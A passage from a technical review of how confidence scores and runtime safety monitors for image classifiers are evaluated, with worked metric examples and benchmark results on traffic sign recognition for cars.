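| ODIN | Weights and gradients | Tune two settings | 2, plus 1 backward |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Control of the dropout layers | None if the network has dropout | 10 to 100 |
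| Deep ensemble | Full control of training | Train every member | 1 per member, usually 5 |
| Confidence branch | Full control of training | Retrain with the hints loss | 1 |
| Evidential network | Full control of training | Retrain with a new output and loss | 1 |
| DUQ | Full control of training | Retrain with centroids | 1 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Activations | Fit means and covariance | 1 |
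| Deep k-nearest neighbours | Activations of every layer | Store training activations | 1, plus a search per layer |
| Reconstruction error | None | Train an autoencoder | 1, through the autoencoder |
| Activation box | Activations | Record ranges for each class | 1 |
| MACS | Weights and activations | Build clusters and reference maps | 1 |
| GAPA | Weights and activations | Store training activations | 1 |
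| TriScore | Logits and late-layer gradients | Calibrate on ordinary images | 3, plus 3 partial backward |
| SpatialUQ | All class probabilities | None | 6 |

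## How a confidence estimator is scored

Papers that propose a confidence estimator usually report one or two numbers for it. These may measure whether the score matches the error rate, whether it ranks right answers above wrong ones, or whether it flags images of things the classifier never trained on. An estimator can pass one of these tests and fail the other two. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) traces the confusion to separate research fields that share the goal of catching a classifier's mistakes but use different metrics and baselines.

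### Calibration

The usual measure for the first question is the expected calibration error. Testers sort the images into bins by score and compare each bin's mean score with the share of its answers that are correct:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of images in bin $b$, and $N$ is the total number of images. *ShiftGuard* (2026), an evaluation of confidence scores for image classifiers, uses 15 equal-width bins.

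If a classifier is right on 93% of images and every answer gets a score of 0.93, the calibration error is zero, but no threshold can separate right answers from wrong ones. If every right answer instead scores 0.52 and every wrong one 0.51, the calibration error rises to 0.41, but a threshold of 0.515 separates them perfectly. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that a monitor doesn't need calibrated scores, since engineers can choose the threshold on held-out images. Calibration does matter if the planner uses the score as a probability or compares scores from two suppliers' components.

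A traffic sign classifier with 99% accuracy probably puts nearly all its scores in the top bin, which runs from 0.933 to 1, so the result depends almost entirely on easy images rather than doubtful ones.

The Brier score combines calibration and ranking in one number. In its simplest form, it is the mean squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. The constant 0.93 gets 0.065, much better than the 0.232 for the perfect ranking, even though a constant score can't separate right answers from wrong ones.

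### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the same measure as the AUC in the earlier results. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Only the order of the scores matters, so AUROC also works for energies and distances that don't look like probabilities.

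AUROC does not measure how many mistakes the classifier makes. This is harmless when all the estimators are tested on the same classifier, but dropout, confidence branches and evidential outputs can change the classifier, so each estimator may be scored on a different set of mistakes. Suppose an estimator has an AUROC of 0.90 on a classifier with 70 errors. Retraining adds 30 new errors, all with lower confidence than any correct answer. If nothing else changes, the AUROC rises to 0.93, although the classifier has become worse.

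Jaeger and colleagues found that ConfidNet, the separate confidence model from Corbière's work, ranked mistakes on CIFAR-100 photographs better than Monte Carlo dropout did. But averaging over dropout passes gave 75.5% accuracy against 73.3%, and dropout scored better when they counted both ranking and accuracy.

The same study found that rounding can lower the AUROC of the softmax baseline. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a softmax score very close to 1 is rounded to exactly 1, and all images with that score tie. In the common 32-bit format, with a single rival class, this happens once the logit lead reaches about 17. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, the AUROC of the plain softmax score was 94.9% with 64-bit numbers, 85.9% with 32-bit numbers and 69.3% with 16-bit numbers. A new estimator could therefore appear to beat the 32-bit baseline by nine points only because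 of rounding. Jaeger and colleagues recommend using 64-bit logits or dividing the logits by a temperature first. Onboard computers often work at low precision to save time, so the baseline needs to be checked for rounding there too.

### A thousand images and two monitors

A car uses one confidence threshold at a time, and every score at that threshold can be computed from four counts: correct predictions accepted, wrong predictions accepted, correct predictions rejected and wrong predictions rejected. Suppose a classifier classifies 930 of 1,000 images correctly. Monitor A accepts 900 of the predictions, of which 18 are wrong, and Monitor B accepts 300, of which 3 are wrong.

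| Measure | Computed as | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Accepted ÷ all images | 90% | 30% |
| Selective risk | Accepted errors ÷ accepted | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Remaining error rate | Accepted errors ÷ all images | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Remaining accuracy rate | Accepted correct answers ÷ all images | 88.2% | 29.7% |
| Detection rate | Rejected errors ÷ all errors | 74.3% | 95.7% |
| False alarm rate | Rejected correct answers ÷ all correct answers | 5.2% | 68.1% |
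| Matthews correlation | See below | 0.59 | 0.15 |

B is more accurate than A on the predictions it accepts, 99% against 98%, but it accepts far fewer. A car with B has a usable correct answer for 29.7% of the images, against 88.2% with A, and runs its fallback on seven images in ten. Compared with A, B makes 15 fewer errors but also gives 585 fewer correct readings, or 39 for each error avoided. That might be worth it if every misreading caused a crash. Selective risk should be reported with coverage, because accuracy on accepted predictions alone would make B look better without showing this trade-off.

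The remaining error rate and remaining accuracy rate come from Henne and colleagues. They are the shares of all images whose answers are accepted and wrong, and accepted and right, so their sum is the coverage. Rejecting more answers can lower the remaining error rate but can never raise the remaining accuracy rate, so a paper has to report both. The rates don't separate the estimator's merit from the classifier's, because a more accurate classifier improves both even with the same poor confidence score.

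The Matthews correlation condenses the four counts into one number. With $D$ rejected errors, $F$ false alarms, $M$ missed errors and $C$ accepted correct answers, it is

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{DC - FM}{\sqrt{(D+F)(D+M)(C+F)(C+M)}}$$

The correlation between a monitor's rejections and the classifier's errors is 1 for a perfect monitor and 0 for one that rejects at random. A low value can come from missed errors or false alarms, and the correlation alone doesn't show which. It also depends on how common errors are. If the classifier were wrong on only 0.7% of images and monitor A kept its detection and false alarm rates, its correlation would drop from 0.59 to 0.25, and more than 90% of its rejections would be false alarms.

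AUROC wouldn't show that drop, because each of the two rates it uses is computed within a single group. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects AUROC because, when one group is much larger, even a small false positive rate can produce many false positives among the detections. A good sign classifier produces this imbalance. Weiss and Tonella (2021), in *Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring*, therefore prefer average precision, which averages the share of rejections that are real errors across thresholds.

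Another common metric is the false alarm rate at 95% detection. Testers set the threshold so that the monitor rejects 95% of the errors, then report the share of correct answers it also rejects. Monitor B rejects 67 of the 70 errors, the smallest number that reaches 95%, and 68% of the correct answers. Many papers on unfamiliar inputs swap the roles. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) treats familiar images as the positives, so the threshold accepts 95% of them, and the false positives are the unfamiliar images it also accepts. Applied to right and wrong answers, this convention gives a threshold close to monitor A's, which accepts 882 of the 930 correct answers and 26% of the errors.

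Two apparently different estimators could easily be the same confidence score with different thresholds. One paper could report a "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate" of 68% for that score and another about 26%, depending on which images each counts as positive. The figure means little unless the paper states that choice. It also describes only one point on the ROC curve, quite possibly one where no carmaker would operate.

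### Averaging over all thresholds

The risk-coverage curve avoids committing to a threshold. Testers sort the $N$ images from the highest score to the lowest, accept the first $k$ and compute the selective risk $R_k$ for every $k$. The area under the curve is the average:

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} R_k$$

A lower AURC is better. It rises if the classifier makes more mistakes or if the confidence score ranks them badly, and Jaeger and colleagues recommended it in 2022 because it covers both. But a single AURC doesn't show which of the two caused a high value. Even with a perfect ranking, AURC is about 0.0025 for a classifier with 93% accuracy and 0.021 for one with 80%.

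AURC also weights a few confident mistakes very heavily. *UtilityBench* (2026) rewrites AURC as a sum over errors, in which an error at rank $j$ among $N$ images contributes $\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=j}^{N}\frac{1}{k}$. The paper is about language models, but the algebra applies to any classifier. With 1,000 images, an error on the top-ranked image counts nearly 11 times as much as one in the middle. The top error should count for more, because any threshold that accepts a middle-ranked image also accepts the top one, but 11 times is hard to justify.

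Jaeger, Lüth and Bungert later helped to write the case against their own recommendation. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, replace the selective risk with the share of all images that are both wrong and accepted. This is the remaining error rate under another name. Its average over all coverages is AUGRC, the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve. The top error now counts twice as much as the middle one. For ordinary right-or-wrong scoring, with accuracy $a$, AUGRC follows directly from the AUROC:

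$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\,a\,(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

With 93% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.90, the result is 0.009, which means that 0.9% of the images are misclassified but accepted, averaged over all coverages. At the same accuracy, a random confidence score gives 3.5% and a perfect one gives 0.25%.

Traub and colleagues compared 13 estimators on six general and medical image datasets, and switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of them. On CIFAR-10, Monte Carlo dropout scored better on AURC than DeepGamblers, a method that trains the classifier with an extra option to abstain, although DeepGamblers was more accurate and better at ranking correct predictions above errors. A few confident errors out of 446 caused this, and they were on images that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. A traffic sign test with fewer than 90 mistakes could be just as sensitive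 to a few bad labels.

Both areas average over thresholds that no car would use. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) shows that AURC estimates the expected selective risk for a randomly chosen target coverage. At 10% coverage, the car would ignore nine signs in ten. *ShiftGuard* also reports the selective risk at coverages of 50%, 70%, 80% and 90%. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which is about identifying molecules, instead fixes a tolerable risk and reports the coverage that the score allows. This seems more natural for a car with a safety requirement.

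### Two benchmarks with traffic signs

Henne and colleagues plotted the remaining accuracy rate against the remaining error rate for confidence thresholds from 0 to 0.995. They compared the softmax score, Monte Carlo dropout with 100 passes, ensembles of seven networks, the learned confidence branch of DeVries and Taylor, and evidential learning. They used handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and the GTSRB traffic sign dataset.

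Ensembles gave the best curve on GTSRB, as they did on the other two datasets. Learned confidence, dropout and softmax followed, close together. Evidential learning was left out of the GTSRB comparison because it had performed too poorly there, although it came close to dropout on CIFAR-10.

The softmax score did better than Henne and colleagues had expected. They attribute this to the small six-layer network they used for most of the comparison. Some evidence from CIFAR-10 supports this explanation, since softmax scores from the much larger VGG16 were far less useful for reducing the remaining error and were worse calibrated. On GTSRB, however, the softmax curve stopped early, meaning that raising the threshold could not reduce the error as far as it did with the other methods. The grid of thresholds may be part of the reason, since no threshold in it could reject a wrong answer that scored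 above 0.995.

The close result for learned confidence is harder to interpret. Henne and colleagues ran it on VGG16, because it worked considerably better there, and ran the other methods on the small six-layer network. A single pass through VGG16 takes far more computing than one through the small network, which offsets some of the method's advantage over ensembles. All the images came from the ordinary test sets, so the benchmark doesn't show how the methods handle fog, foreign signs or attacks.

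Weiss and Tonella used a harder set of European traffic signs, pooled from several sources, with many poor-quality images. Their single network got 81% right. They set each threshold to reject a target share of the network's correct answers on held-out images. With a target of 1%, the softmax monitor accepted 89% of the test images, and the network was right on 90% of those. With a target of 10%, it accepted 75%, and the network was right on 97%. In Henne and colleagues' terms, the stricter threshold cut the remaining error rate from about 9% to 2% and the remaining accuracy rate from 80% to 73%.

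Their own summary measure, the $S_1$ score, is the harmonic mean of coverage and accuracy among accepted images:

$$S_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{coverage} \times \text{accuracy}}{\text{coverage} + \text{accuracy}}$$

Monitor A would get 0.94 and monitor B 0.46. By this measure, the plain softmax score had the best average rank of 11 estimators on the traffic signs, across three thresholds and both ordinary and corrupted images. Ensembles scored by entropy tied for last on the traffic signs but came first on CIFAR-10, where the plain softmax score came ninth.

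The two benchmarks give different results for ensembles on traffic signs, and the metric explains at least part of the difference. At the 10% target on ordinary images, the entropy ensemble accepted 69% of images and was right on 98% of those. It therefore accepted wrong readings on about 1.4% of all images, against 2.3% for softmax, but it also accepted about five percentage points fewer correct readings. $S_1$ gives equal weight to the acceptance rate and the accuracy on accepted images, which ranks softmax higher. A carmaker more worried about misread signs could reasonably prefer the ensemble. Weiss and Tonella also define versions of the score with unequal weights.

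### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

None of the measures described so far distinguishes a stop sign misread as "speed limit 30" from a "speed limit 30" sign misread as "speed limit 20". *UtilityBench* proves that two systems can have the same selective risk at every coverage, and therefore the same AURC, even when one system's errors are more serious than the other's.

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, start from the consequences instead. For each prediction they estimate a safety return $S$, which is low if an accident may follow, and a mission return $M$, which is low if the vehicle makes no progress. They then average over the test images:

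$$\begin{aligned}
\text{safety gain} &= \text{mean}\,(S_{\text{with monitor}} - S_{\text{without}})\\
\text{residual hazard} &= \text{mean}\,(S_{\text{perfect classifier}} - S_{\text{with monitor}})\\
\text{availability cost} &= \text{mean}\,(M_{\text{without}} - M_{\text{with monitor}})
\end{aligned}$$

In the simplest version, each accepted error reduces safety by one unit and each rejected correct answer reduces progress by one unit. Monitor A then has a safety gain of 5.2%, a residual hazard of 1.8% and an availability cost of 4.8%. Monitor B has 6.7%, 0.3% and 63.3%. For both monitors, the safety gain and residual hazard add up to the classifier's 7% error rate, and the residual hazard again equals the remaining error rate.

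The formulas are more informative when errors are weighted by how dangerous they are. If a misread stop sign counts as ten units of hazard and any other mistake as one, a monitor that accepts 18 errors per 1,000 images, including one misread stop sign, leaves 27 units of hazard. A monitor that accepts 18 errors, including nine misread stop signs, leaves 99. The result is only as good as the chosen weights, which is also true when all errors are weighted equally.

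Rejecting a correct answer can also be dangerous, and coverage and selective risk don't measure that danger. Guerin and colleagues give the example of a drone that must make an emergency landing. If its monitor rejects a good landing site, there may be no other. For some images, the monitor's safety gain was negative. A car faces a similar danger if it discards a correct reading of a stop sign.

Their driving test used a simulator in which a pedestrian steps out between parked cars. A detector looked for pedestrians, and a monitor stopped the car if image contrast fell too low or if detections jumped implausibly between frames. They ran 53 simulations with faults such as smoke, sun flare and lost pixels. The monitor looked good when they scored it frame by frame on the detector's errors, with a safety gain of 0.187, a residual hazard of 0.060 and an availability cost of only 0.065. But when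 they scored what happened to the car, the monitor had prevented half of the accidents and cut driving time by 80%. In this simulation a single alarm ended the drive, so one false alarm lost all the remaining frames. A car that only slowed down for a moment would lose much less driving time, but its per-frame score would be the same.

### Scoring on errors or on unfamiliar inputs

The third question is whether a score flags unfamiliar images, which a separate AUROC measures. The formula is the same, but images are labeled by where they came from instead of by whether the classifier was right.

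This can reverse a comparison. Suppose a test set holds 800 clear German signs, of which the classifier misreads 10, 100 foggy German signs, of which it misreads 7, and 100 Chinese signs, on which every answer is wrong. Monitor C rejects only the foggy and Chinese signs, and it rejects all of them. Monitor D rejects 95 Chinese signs, 14 German signs that the classifier misread (8 clear and 6 foggy), and 20 German signs that it read correctly (10 clear and 10 foggy).

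| Count | Monitor C | Monitor D |
|---|---|---|
| Foggy or Chinese signs rejected, of 200 | 200 | 111 |
| Clear German signs rejected, of 800 | 0 | 18 |
| Wrong answers rejected, of 117 | 107 | 109 |
| Correct answers rejected, of 883 | 93 | 20 |

C detects unusual images perfectly and D detects them poorly, but D is better on both counts at detecting wrong answers.

Guerin and colleagues found a similar but less clear-cut result on CIFAR-10 images with altered brightness. They trained one monitor on the classifier's features and another on an autoencoder's. When the monitors were scored on detecting the classifier's errors, neither was better overall, because the autoencoder monitor had a larger safety gain (0.184 against 0.074) but about twice the availability cost (0.304 against 0.154). When they were scored on detecting altered images, the autoencoder monitor had a much higher safety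 gain. The monitor on the classifier's features also rejected about 23% of the wrong answers and about 23% of the right ones, which is no better than rejecting at random. A test that only scored the detection of altered images could miss this weakness.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) compared six monitors on 27 general image test sets, with two networks each. Activation boxes clearly caught the largest share of errors, but they had no apparent lead at spotting unfamiliar images. The study also used the true labels to simulate a perfect detector of unfamiliar images. When those images came from new classes, the detector still missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in the median case, because the classifier also misclassifies familiar images. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026),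 on landing aircraft by camera, also treats unfamiliarity as at best a rough proxy for error.

The figure of 7% probably makes the detector look better than it is, because it depends on the mix of images. Adding 1,000 unfamiliar signs to the earlier 1,000 images with their 70 errors gives 1,070 errors, and a perfect detector of unfamiliar signs catches 1,000 of them, or 93%. With only 20 unfamiliar signs, which is closer to what a car might meet, it catches 20 of 90 errors, or 22%.

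Jaeger and colleagues also object that the usual test counts rejecting a misread familiar sign as a false alarm. When they test only for new classes, they leave out misread familiar images. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) keeps both misread familiar images and new classes in the test, and gives the monitor a separate score and threshold for each. Its measure, DS-AURC, uses the best pair of thresholds at each coverage, so adding a second score can never make the result worse. The result is an optimistic bound, because a car's thresholds have to be fixed before anyone knows which answers are wrong.

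## Corrupted images and unfamiliar signs

Testers rarely have thousands of labelled photographs of road signs in fog, so they usually add fog to ordinary images by computer. Each altered image keeps its label, so they can check both the classifier's answer and its confidence. Images of unfamiliar signs need no alteration, but testers must make sure the classifier was not trained on those classes of sign.

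### Synthetic fog, snow, blur and noise

The standard collection of corruptions has 15 kinds in four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital effects. Each comes at five severities, which gives 75 versions of every test image. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies all 75 to small general photographs, and Jaeger and colleagues use the same collection. The main results in both papers are averages over the severities, which can hide that a confidence score works in light fog but fails in heavy fog.

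Papers use words such as "fog" and "snow" for quite different calculations. Khandal and Vidyarthi (2021), in *Exploring Credibility Scoring Metrics of Perception Systems for Autonomous Driving*, made snow by turning random pixels white and fog by blurring every pixel equally. They tested a detector on road scenes and measured mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and covers both finding and labelling objects. It fell from 0.79 in light fog to 0.17 in heavy fog. In snow it was 0.89 at both the low and medium settings and 0.60 at the highest. They attribute fog's larger effect to blur, which weakens the edges that a detector relies on. A result for "heavy fog" may therefore not carry over to another paper's heavy fog, let alone to real fog, which hides distant objects more than near ones. A uniform effect is more realistic for a cropped sign, which is all at one distance, than for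 a whole street.

In the same experiments, blur and noise together lowered the detector's mean confidence from 0.953 to 0.858 and raised its error rate from 14% to about 27%. Confidence fell less than accuracy, so the gap between them grew from about 9 percentage points to about 13.

### Signs from another country

Unknown classes can look similar to the known ones, like Belgian signs shown to a classifier of German signs, or very different, like photographs of frogs and ships. Very different images are easier to obtain and usually easier to recognize as unknown. They are also less relevant to a car, because its sign detector sends the classifier only regions that look like signs, which excludes most of these images.

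Before testers use foreign signs as unknown inputs, they have to remove the classes the classifier already knows. Belgium and Germany, for example, share many signs, including the red octagonal stop sign. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 Belgian test signs belong to known classes. A monitor that accepts those 600 and rejects the other 400 is correct on every sign, but if the testers count all the Belgian signs as unknown, its detection rate is 40%, while a monitor that rejects everything gets 100%. Woitschek and Schneider removed the shared classes from their Chinese signs. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, did the same with general photographs, removing ImageNet classes that resembled those of CIFAR-10.

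The foreign signs also come from different cameras and roads, so a monitor may detect the change of camera instead of the unfamiliar class. Jaeger and colleagues avoid this in some of their tests by training on a random 60% of a dataset's classes and using the rest as unknowns. With GTSRB, that would mean training on 26 of the 43 signs and testing on the other 17. However, the classifier tested would then differ from the one used in the car.

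Some signs belong to a known class but have an unfamiliar form, such as a home-made version of an official sign. Mishra and colleagues separate these from signs with no equivalent among their 41 classes. Edge-TSR labelled one sign of the second kind, a large blue direction board, "unknown" with a score of 91%. A high score for "unknown" means that the car should not use the reading as a sign, so the software has to check the label as well as the score.

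### Why confidence can stay high far from the training data

Many image classifiers consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and in each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Hein and colleagues use this to prove that the softmax score of such a network almost always approaches 100% far from the training data.

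The proof takes an input $x$ and multiplies it by a growing number $\alpha$. Since there are only finitely many regions, the scaled input eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on, the logit of class $k$ is

$$z_k(\alpha x) = \alpha s_k + a_k$$

with a fixed slope $s_k$ and a fixed constant $a_k$. The class with the largest slope pulls ahead, and its lead grows in proportion to $\alpha$. With two classes, slopes of 2 and 1.5 and equal constants, the leading class scores 88% at $\alpha = 4$ and 99.3% at $\alpha = 10$. The proof requires only that no two classes have identical linear parts in the region, which a normally trained network will hardly ever violate.

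Temperature scaling only delays the effect. With $T = 2$, the score reaches 99.3% at $\alpha = 20$ instead of $\alpha = 10$. ODIN does not help either, because its first step moves the input towards higher confidence.

However, pixel values have a maximum, so an image cannot be scaled indefinitely, and Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem does not apply directly to images. Vision transformers also contain operations that are not piecewise linear, and a Belgian sign is hardly far from German ones in the theorem's sense.

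An illustration in Zhu and colleagues is more useful for signs. They place two known classes on a line, each with a bell-shaped distribution of the same width. If the centres are at −2 and +2 and the variance is 1, the exact probability of the right-hand class at position $x$ is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-4x}}$$

The classifier's confidence is 50% halfway between the classes, 99.97% at the centre of the right-hand class, and higher still at $x = 8$, where a training example is extremely unlikely. An unfamiliar sign therefore gets a low score if it lands between two known classes, but it can score higher than a typical known sign if it lands on the far side of a class. These probabilities are correct if only two classes exist, so a more accurate classifier would not remove the problem.

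Changing how a network is trained can reduce its overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs. Hein and colleagues fill half of each training batch with noise images and penalise confident predictions on them. A stronger version first uses PGD to search around each noise image for the point where the network is most confident. This lowered confidence on noise and unrelated photographs while keeping accuracy on the original task similar. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds an extra class to the network, and proves that in a ReLU network this class comes to dominate the known ones as the input moves away from the training data.

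### The LAAS benchmark

Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, ran one of the broadest tests of monitors on traffic signs. They work at LAAS-CNRS, a research laboratory in Toulouse. Their classifier was LeNet, a small network of a design from the 1990s with about 100,000 weights, and they attached three monitors to it in turn:

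- A reconstruction monitor called ALOOC has one network per class that rebuilds the image. It rejects an image if the reconstruction error exceeds the average for that class in training.
- An activation-box monitor reduces the activations of a hidden layer to two dimensions and rejects any image that falls outside the boxes around the training images.
- ODIN, with a temperature of 1,000, rejects an image if its score is below the lowest score on the training images.

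The 79 test sets draw on GTSRB, CIFAR-10 and a Belgian collection with 62 classes. They cover new classes, noise, camera failures, shifts such as fog and rotation, and FGSM attacks. The noise and shift sets use 19 transformations at two severities. Each combines a fully transformed dataset, including the images the classifier had trained on, with ordinary images held out from training.

The table gives the Matthews correlation for separating ordinary images from new or altered ones, where 0 is no better than chance.

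| Known images | Images to detect | Reconstruction | Activation box | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German signs | Belgian signs | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| German signs | CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| German signs | Heavy snow | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| German signs | Heavy fog | −0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| German signs | Rotation | 0.00 | 0.09 | −0.12 |
| German signs | FGSM | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.11 |
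| CIFAR-10 | German signs | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | Heavy snow | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-10 | Heavy fog | 0.47 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation | 0.00 | 0.02 | −0.10 |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.06 |

Most values are close to zero, and a statistical test over all 79 sets found no significant difference between the monitors. The only strong result is 0.81, for the reconstruction monitor on snowy signs, but the same monitor did worse than chance in fog. This may be because white specks are hard to rebuild, while fog removes detail and leaves a smoother image that is easier to rebuild than a clear one. However, the pattern is reversed on CIFAR-10, so this explanation is incomplete.

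The error rates behind these correlations are hard to interpret. On German signs, the reconstruction monitor's published false positive rate is 0% in the snow test and 93% in the fog test. False positives should come from the ordinary images, which were the same kind of clear sign in both tests, so the two rates should be similar. ODIN's false negative rate on German signs is 2% for snow, fog, rotation and FGSM alike, although the share of missed alterations should depend on the alteration. Ferreira and colleagues probably counted the ordinary images as the positives in these tests. If so, the reconstruction monitor caught practically every snowy sign and missed 93% of the foggy ones. The Matthews correlation is the same whichever kind of image counts as positive. The reconstruction monitor's correlations of zero for rotation look like an artefact, because the precision of 1.0 and recall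 of 0.45 listed for the German signs would give a positive correlation in any test set that contained both kinds of image.

The paper doesn't mention removing shared classes from the Belgian data, and its scoring rule counts every accepted Belgian sign as a miss, even a stop sign that the classifier identifies correctly. The low correlations therefore probably understate how useful the monitors would be in Belgium.

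Ferreira and colleagues also measured how much the monitors hurt performance on ordinary images, using the correlation between the system's final output and the true class. On German signs, the classifier alone reached 0.96. Adding a monitor reduced the correlation to 0.64 with activation boxes, 0.51 with reconstruction and 0.50 with ODIN. On CIFAR-10, the monitors reduced it from 0.74 to between 0.53 and 0.64. All three monitors discarded so many correct answers that the system did better on ordinary images without them.

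The monitors also took far longer to run than the classifier. The times below are per-image averages from the tests with new classes, run on a laptop processor, and the memory figures are for German signs.

| Monitor | Classifier time | Monitor time | Total time | Classifier memory | Monitor memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 7.0 ms | 221.7 ms | 228.8 ms | 3.8 MB | 98.9 MB |
| Activation box | 2.1 ms | 52.9 ms | 55.1 ms | 4.3 MB | 6.4 MB |
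| ODIN | 0.7 ms | 24.6 ms | 25.4 ms | 2.0 MB | 1.5 MB |

At 50 km/h, a car travels about 3 metres in the 229 milliseconds the reconstruction monitor takes to check one sign. The monitor's memory use comes from storing 43 separate networks. The times are only a rough guide, because each monitor ran in a different software library, and the same small classifier took ten times as long in one library as in another. ODIN's two extra passes should not take 35 times as long as classifying the image, so much of its time was probably avoidable overhead.

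Ferreira and colleagues conclude that monitors of this kind are not good enough for safety-critical use. Their use of LeNet, an old network, limits that conclusion for ODIN and the activation boxes, which depend on what the network has learned. It matters less for the reconstruction monitor, which has its own networks.

The thresholds are a more serious limitation. Ferreira and colleagues chose them without looking at any altered or unknown images, which is realistic, but the rules were crude. One monitor used the average reconstruction error of each class as its threshold. Many ordinary images will exceed that average, so the monitor was bound to reject many correct classifications. With 43 classes and a temperature of 1,000, every ODIN score lies close to 1/43, or 0.0233. The threshold was 0.0237, so a tiny change in it could alter the result completely. The paper reports no AUROC, which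 would have shown whether the scores were useless or only the threshold was badly chosen. It also leaves out the obvious comparison, a threshold on the plain softmax score.

### Catching the mistakes that corruption causes

Jaeger and colleagues used their FD-Shifts benchmark to test how well confidence estimators detect a classifier's mistakes when images differ from the training data. The benchmark contains general photographs, house numbers, wildlife camera pictures and tissue samples, but no road signs. The shifts it tests are corruptions, unfamiliar varieties of known classes, and new classes. The estimators include softmax, Monte Carlo dropout with 50 passes, ConfidNet, the confidence branch of DeVries and Taylor, and the Mahalanobis distance. No published method beat the plain softmax score across the whole range of tests.

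The table shows some of the results for classifiers trained on CIFAR-100. The values are AURC multiplied by 1,000, and lower is better. VGG-13 is an older convolutional network, and the vision transformer was pretrained on the much larger ImageNet dataset.

| Estimator | Network | Ordinary images | Corrupted images | Similar new classes | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | VGG-13 | 70 | 289 | 312 | 533 |
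| Softmax averaged over dropout | VGG-13 | 67 | 269 | 311 | 546 |
| ConfidNet | VGG-13 | 73 | 290 | 321 | 552 |
| Confidence branch | VGG-13 | 91 | 327 | 332 | 617 |
| Softmax | Vision transformer | 14 | 69 | 238 | 456 |
| Softmax averaged over dropout | Vision transformer | 14 | 91 | 240 | 490 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Vision transformer | 21 | 83 | 219 | 470 |

The Mahalanobis distance did best on similar new classes but worse than softmax on ordinary and corrupted images. The choice of network mattered far more than the choice of estimator. With softmax, replacing VGG-13 with the pretrained vision transformer cut the value for corrupted images from 289 to 69, largely because accuracy on those images rose from 47% to 77%. Jaeger and colleagues found that the two kinds of network were about equally good at ranking the mistakes they made.

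The benchmark results also cast doubt on separating uncertainty into two kinds. Average entropy did slightly better than disagreement between dropout passes on ordinary images, as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts that disagreement will do better under distribution shift, but the results showed no such advantage.

Fixed thresholds also became less reliable. For ConfidNet on CIFAR-100, Jaeger and colleagues chose thresholds meant to keep the error rate among accepted answers below 15%. The error rate stayed below that limit on ordinary test images but began to exceed it on corrupted ones. A carmaker that sets its threshold on clear images should expect the same problem in fog.

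Zhu and colleagues measured how much corruption worsens the ranking. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the softmax score's AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones fell from 90% on clean images to an average of 80% over the 75 corruptions. With a threshold that accepts 95% of the correct answers, the share of wrong answers accepted rose from 43% to 70%.

Scores designed for unknown classes did not do better at detecting misread images. With the same network on clean images, the energy score reached 85% and ODIN 79%, although both beat softmax at detecting unknown classes. As the two bell curves illustrate, these scores may miss some misread images because such images mostly lie between known classes, where the class probability is low but the distance from the training data need not be large.

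Their training method, FMFP, did help. It looks for weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much, and averages the weights from several points in training. The idea is that a correct answer that survives small changes to the weights has a wide margin over its rivals, while a wrong one tends to have a narrow margin. With the plain softmax score and a single forward pass, FMFP raised the AUROC on corrupted images from 80% to 85%. These results are not evidence about driving images, but plain softmax performed well here, which agrees with Weiss and Tonella's test on European signs.

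### Newer networks and driving images

Results from 2025 overturn one of the LAAS findings, because telling German signs from very different images is nearly solved with a modern classifier. In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks*, Kirchheim and Ortmeier (2025) trained a larger convolutional network on GTSRB and tested it against scenes, objects, plants, animals and pure noise. Plain softmax reached an AUROC of 99.0%, the Mahalanobis distance 99.2% and an ensemble 99.8%. The choice of network still affects the result, since an ensemble of vision transformers reached 99.9% but one of ResNet-18 networks reached only 96.8%.

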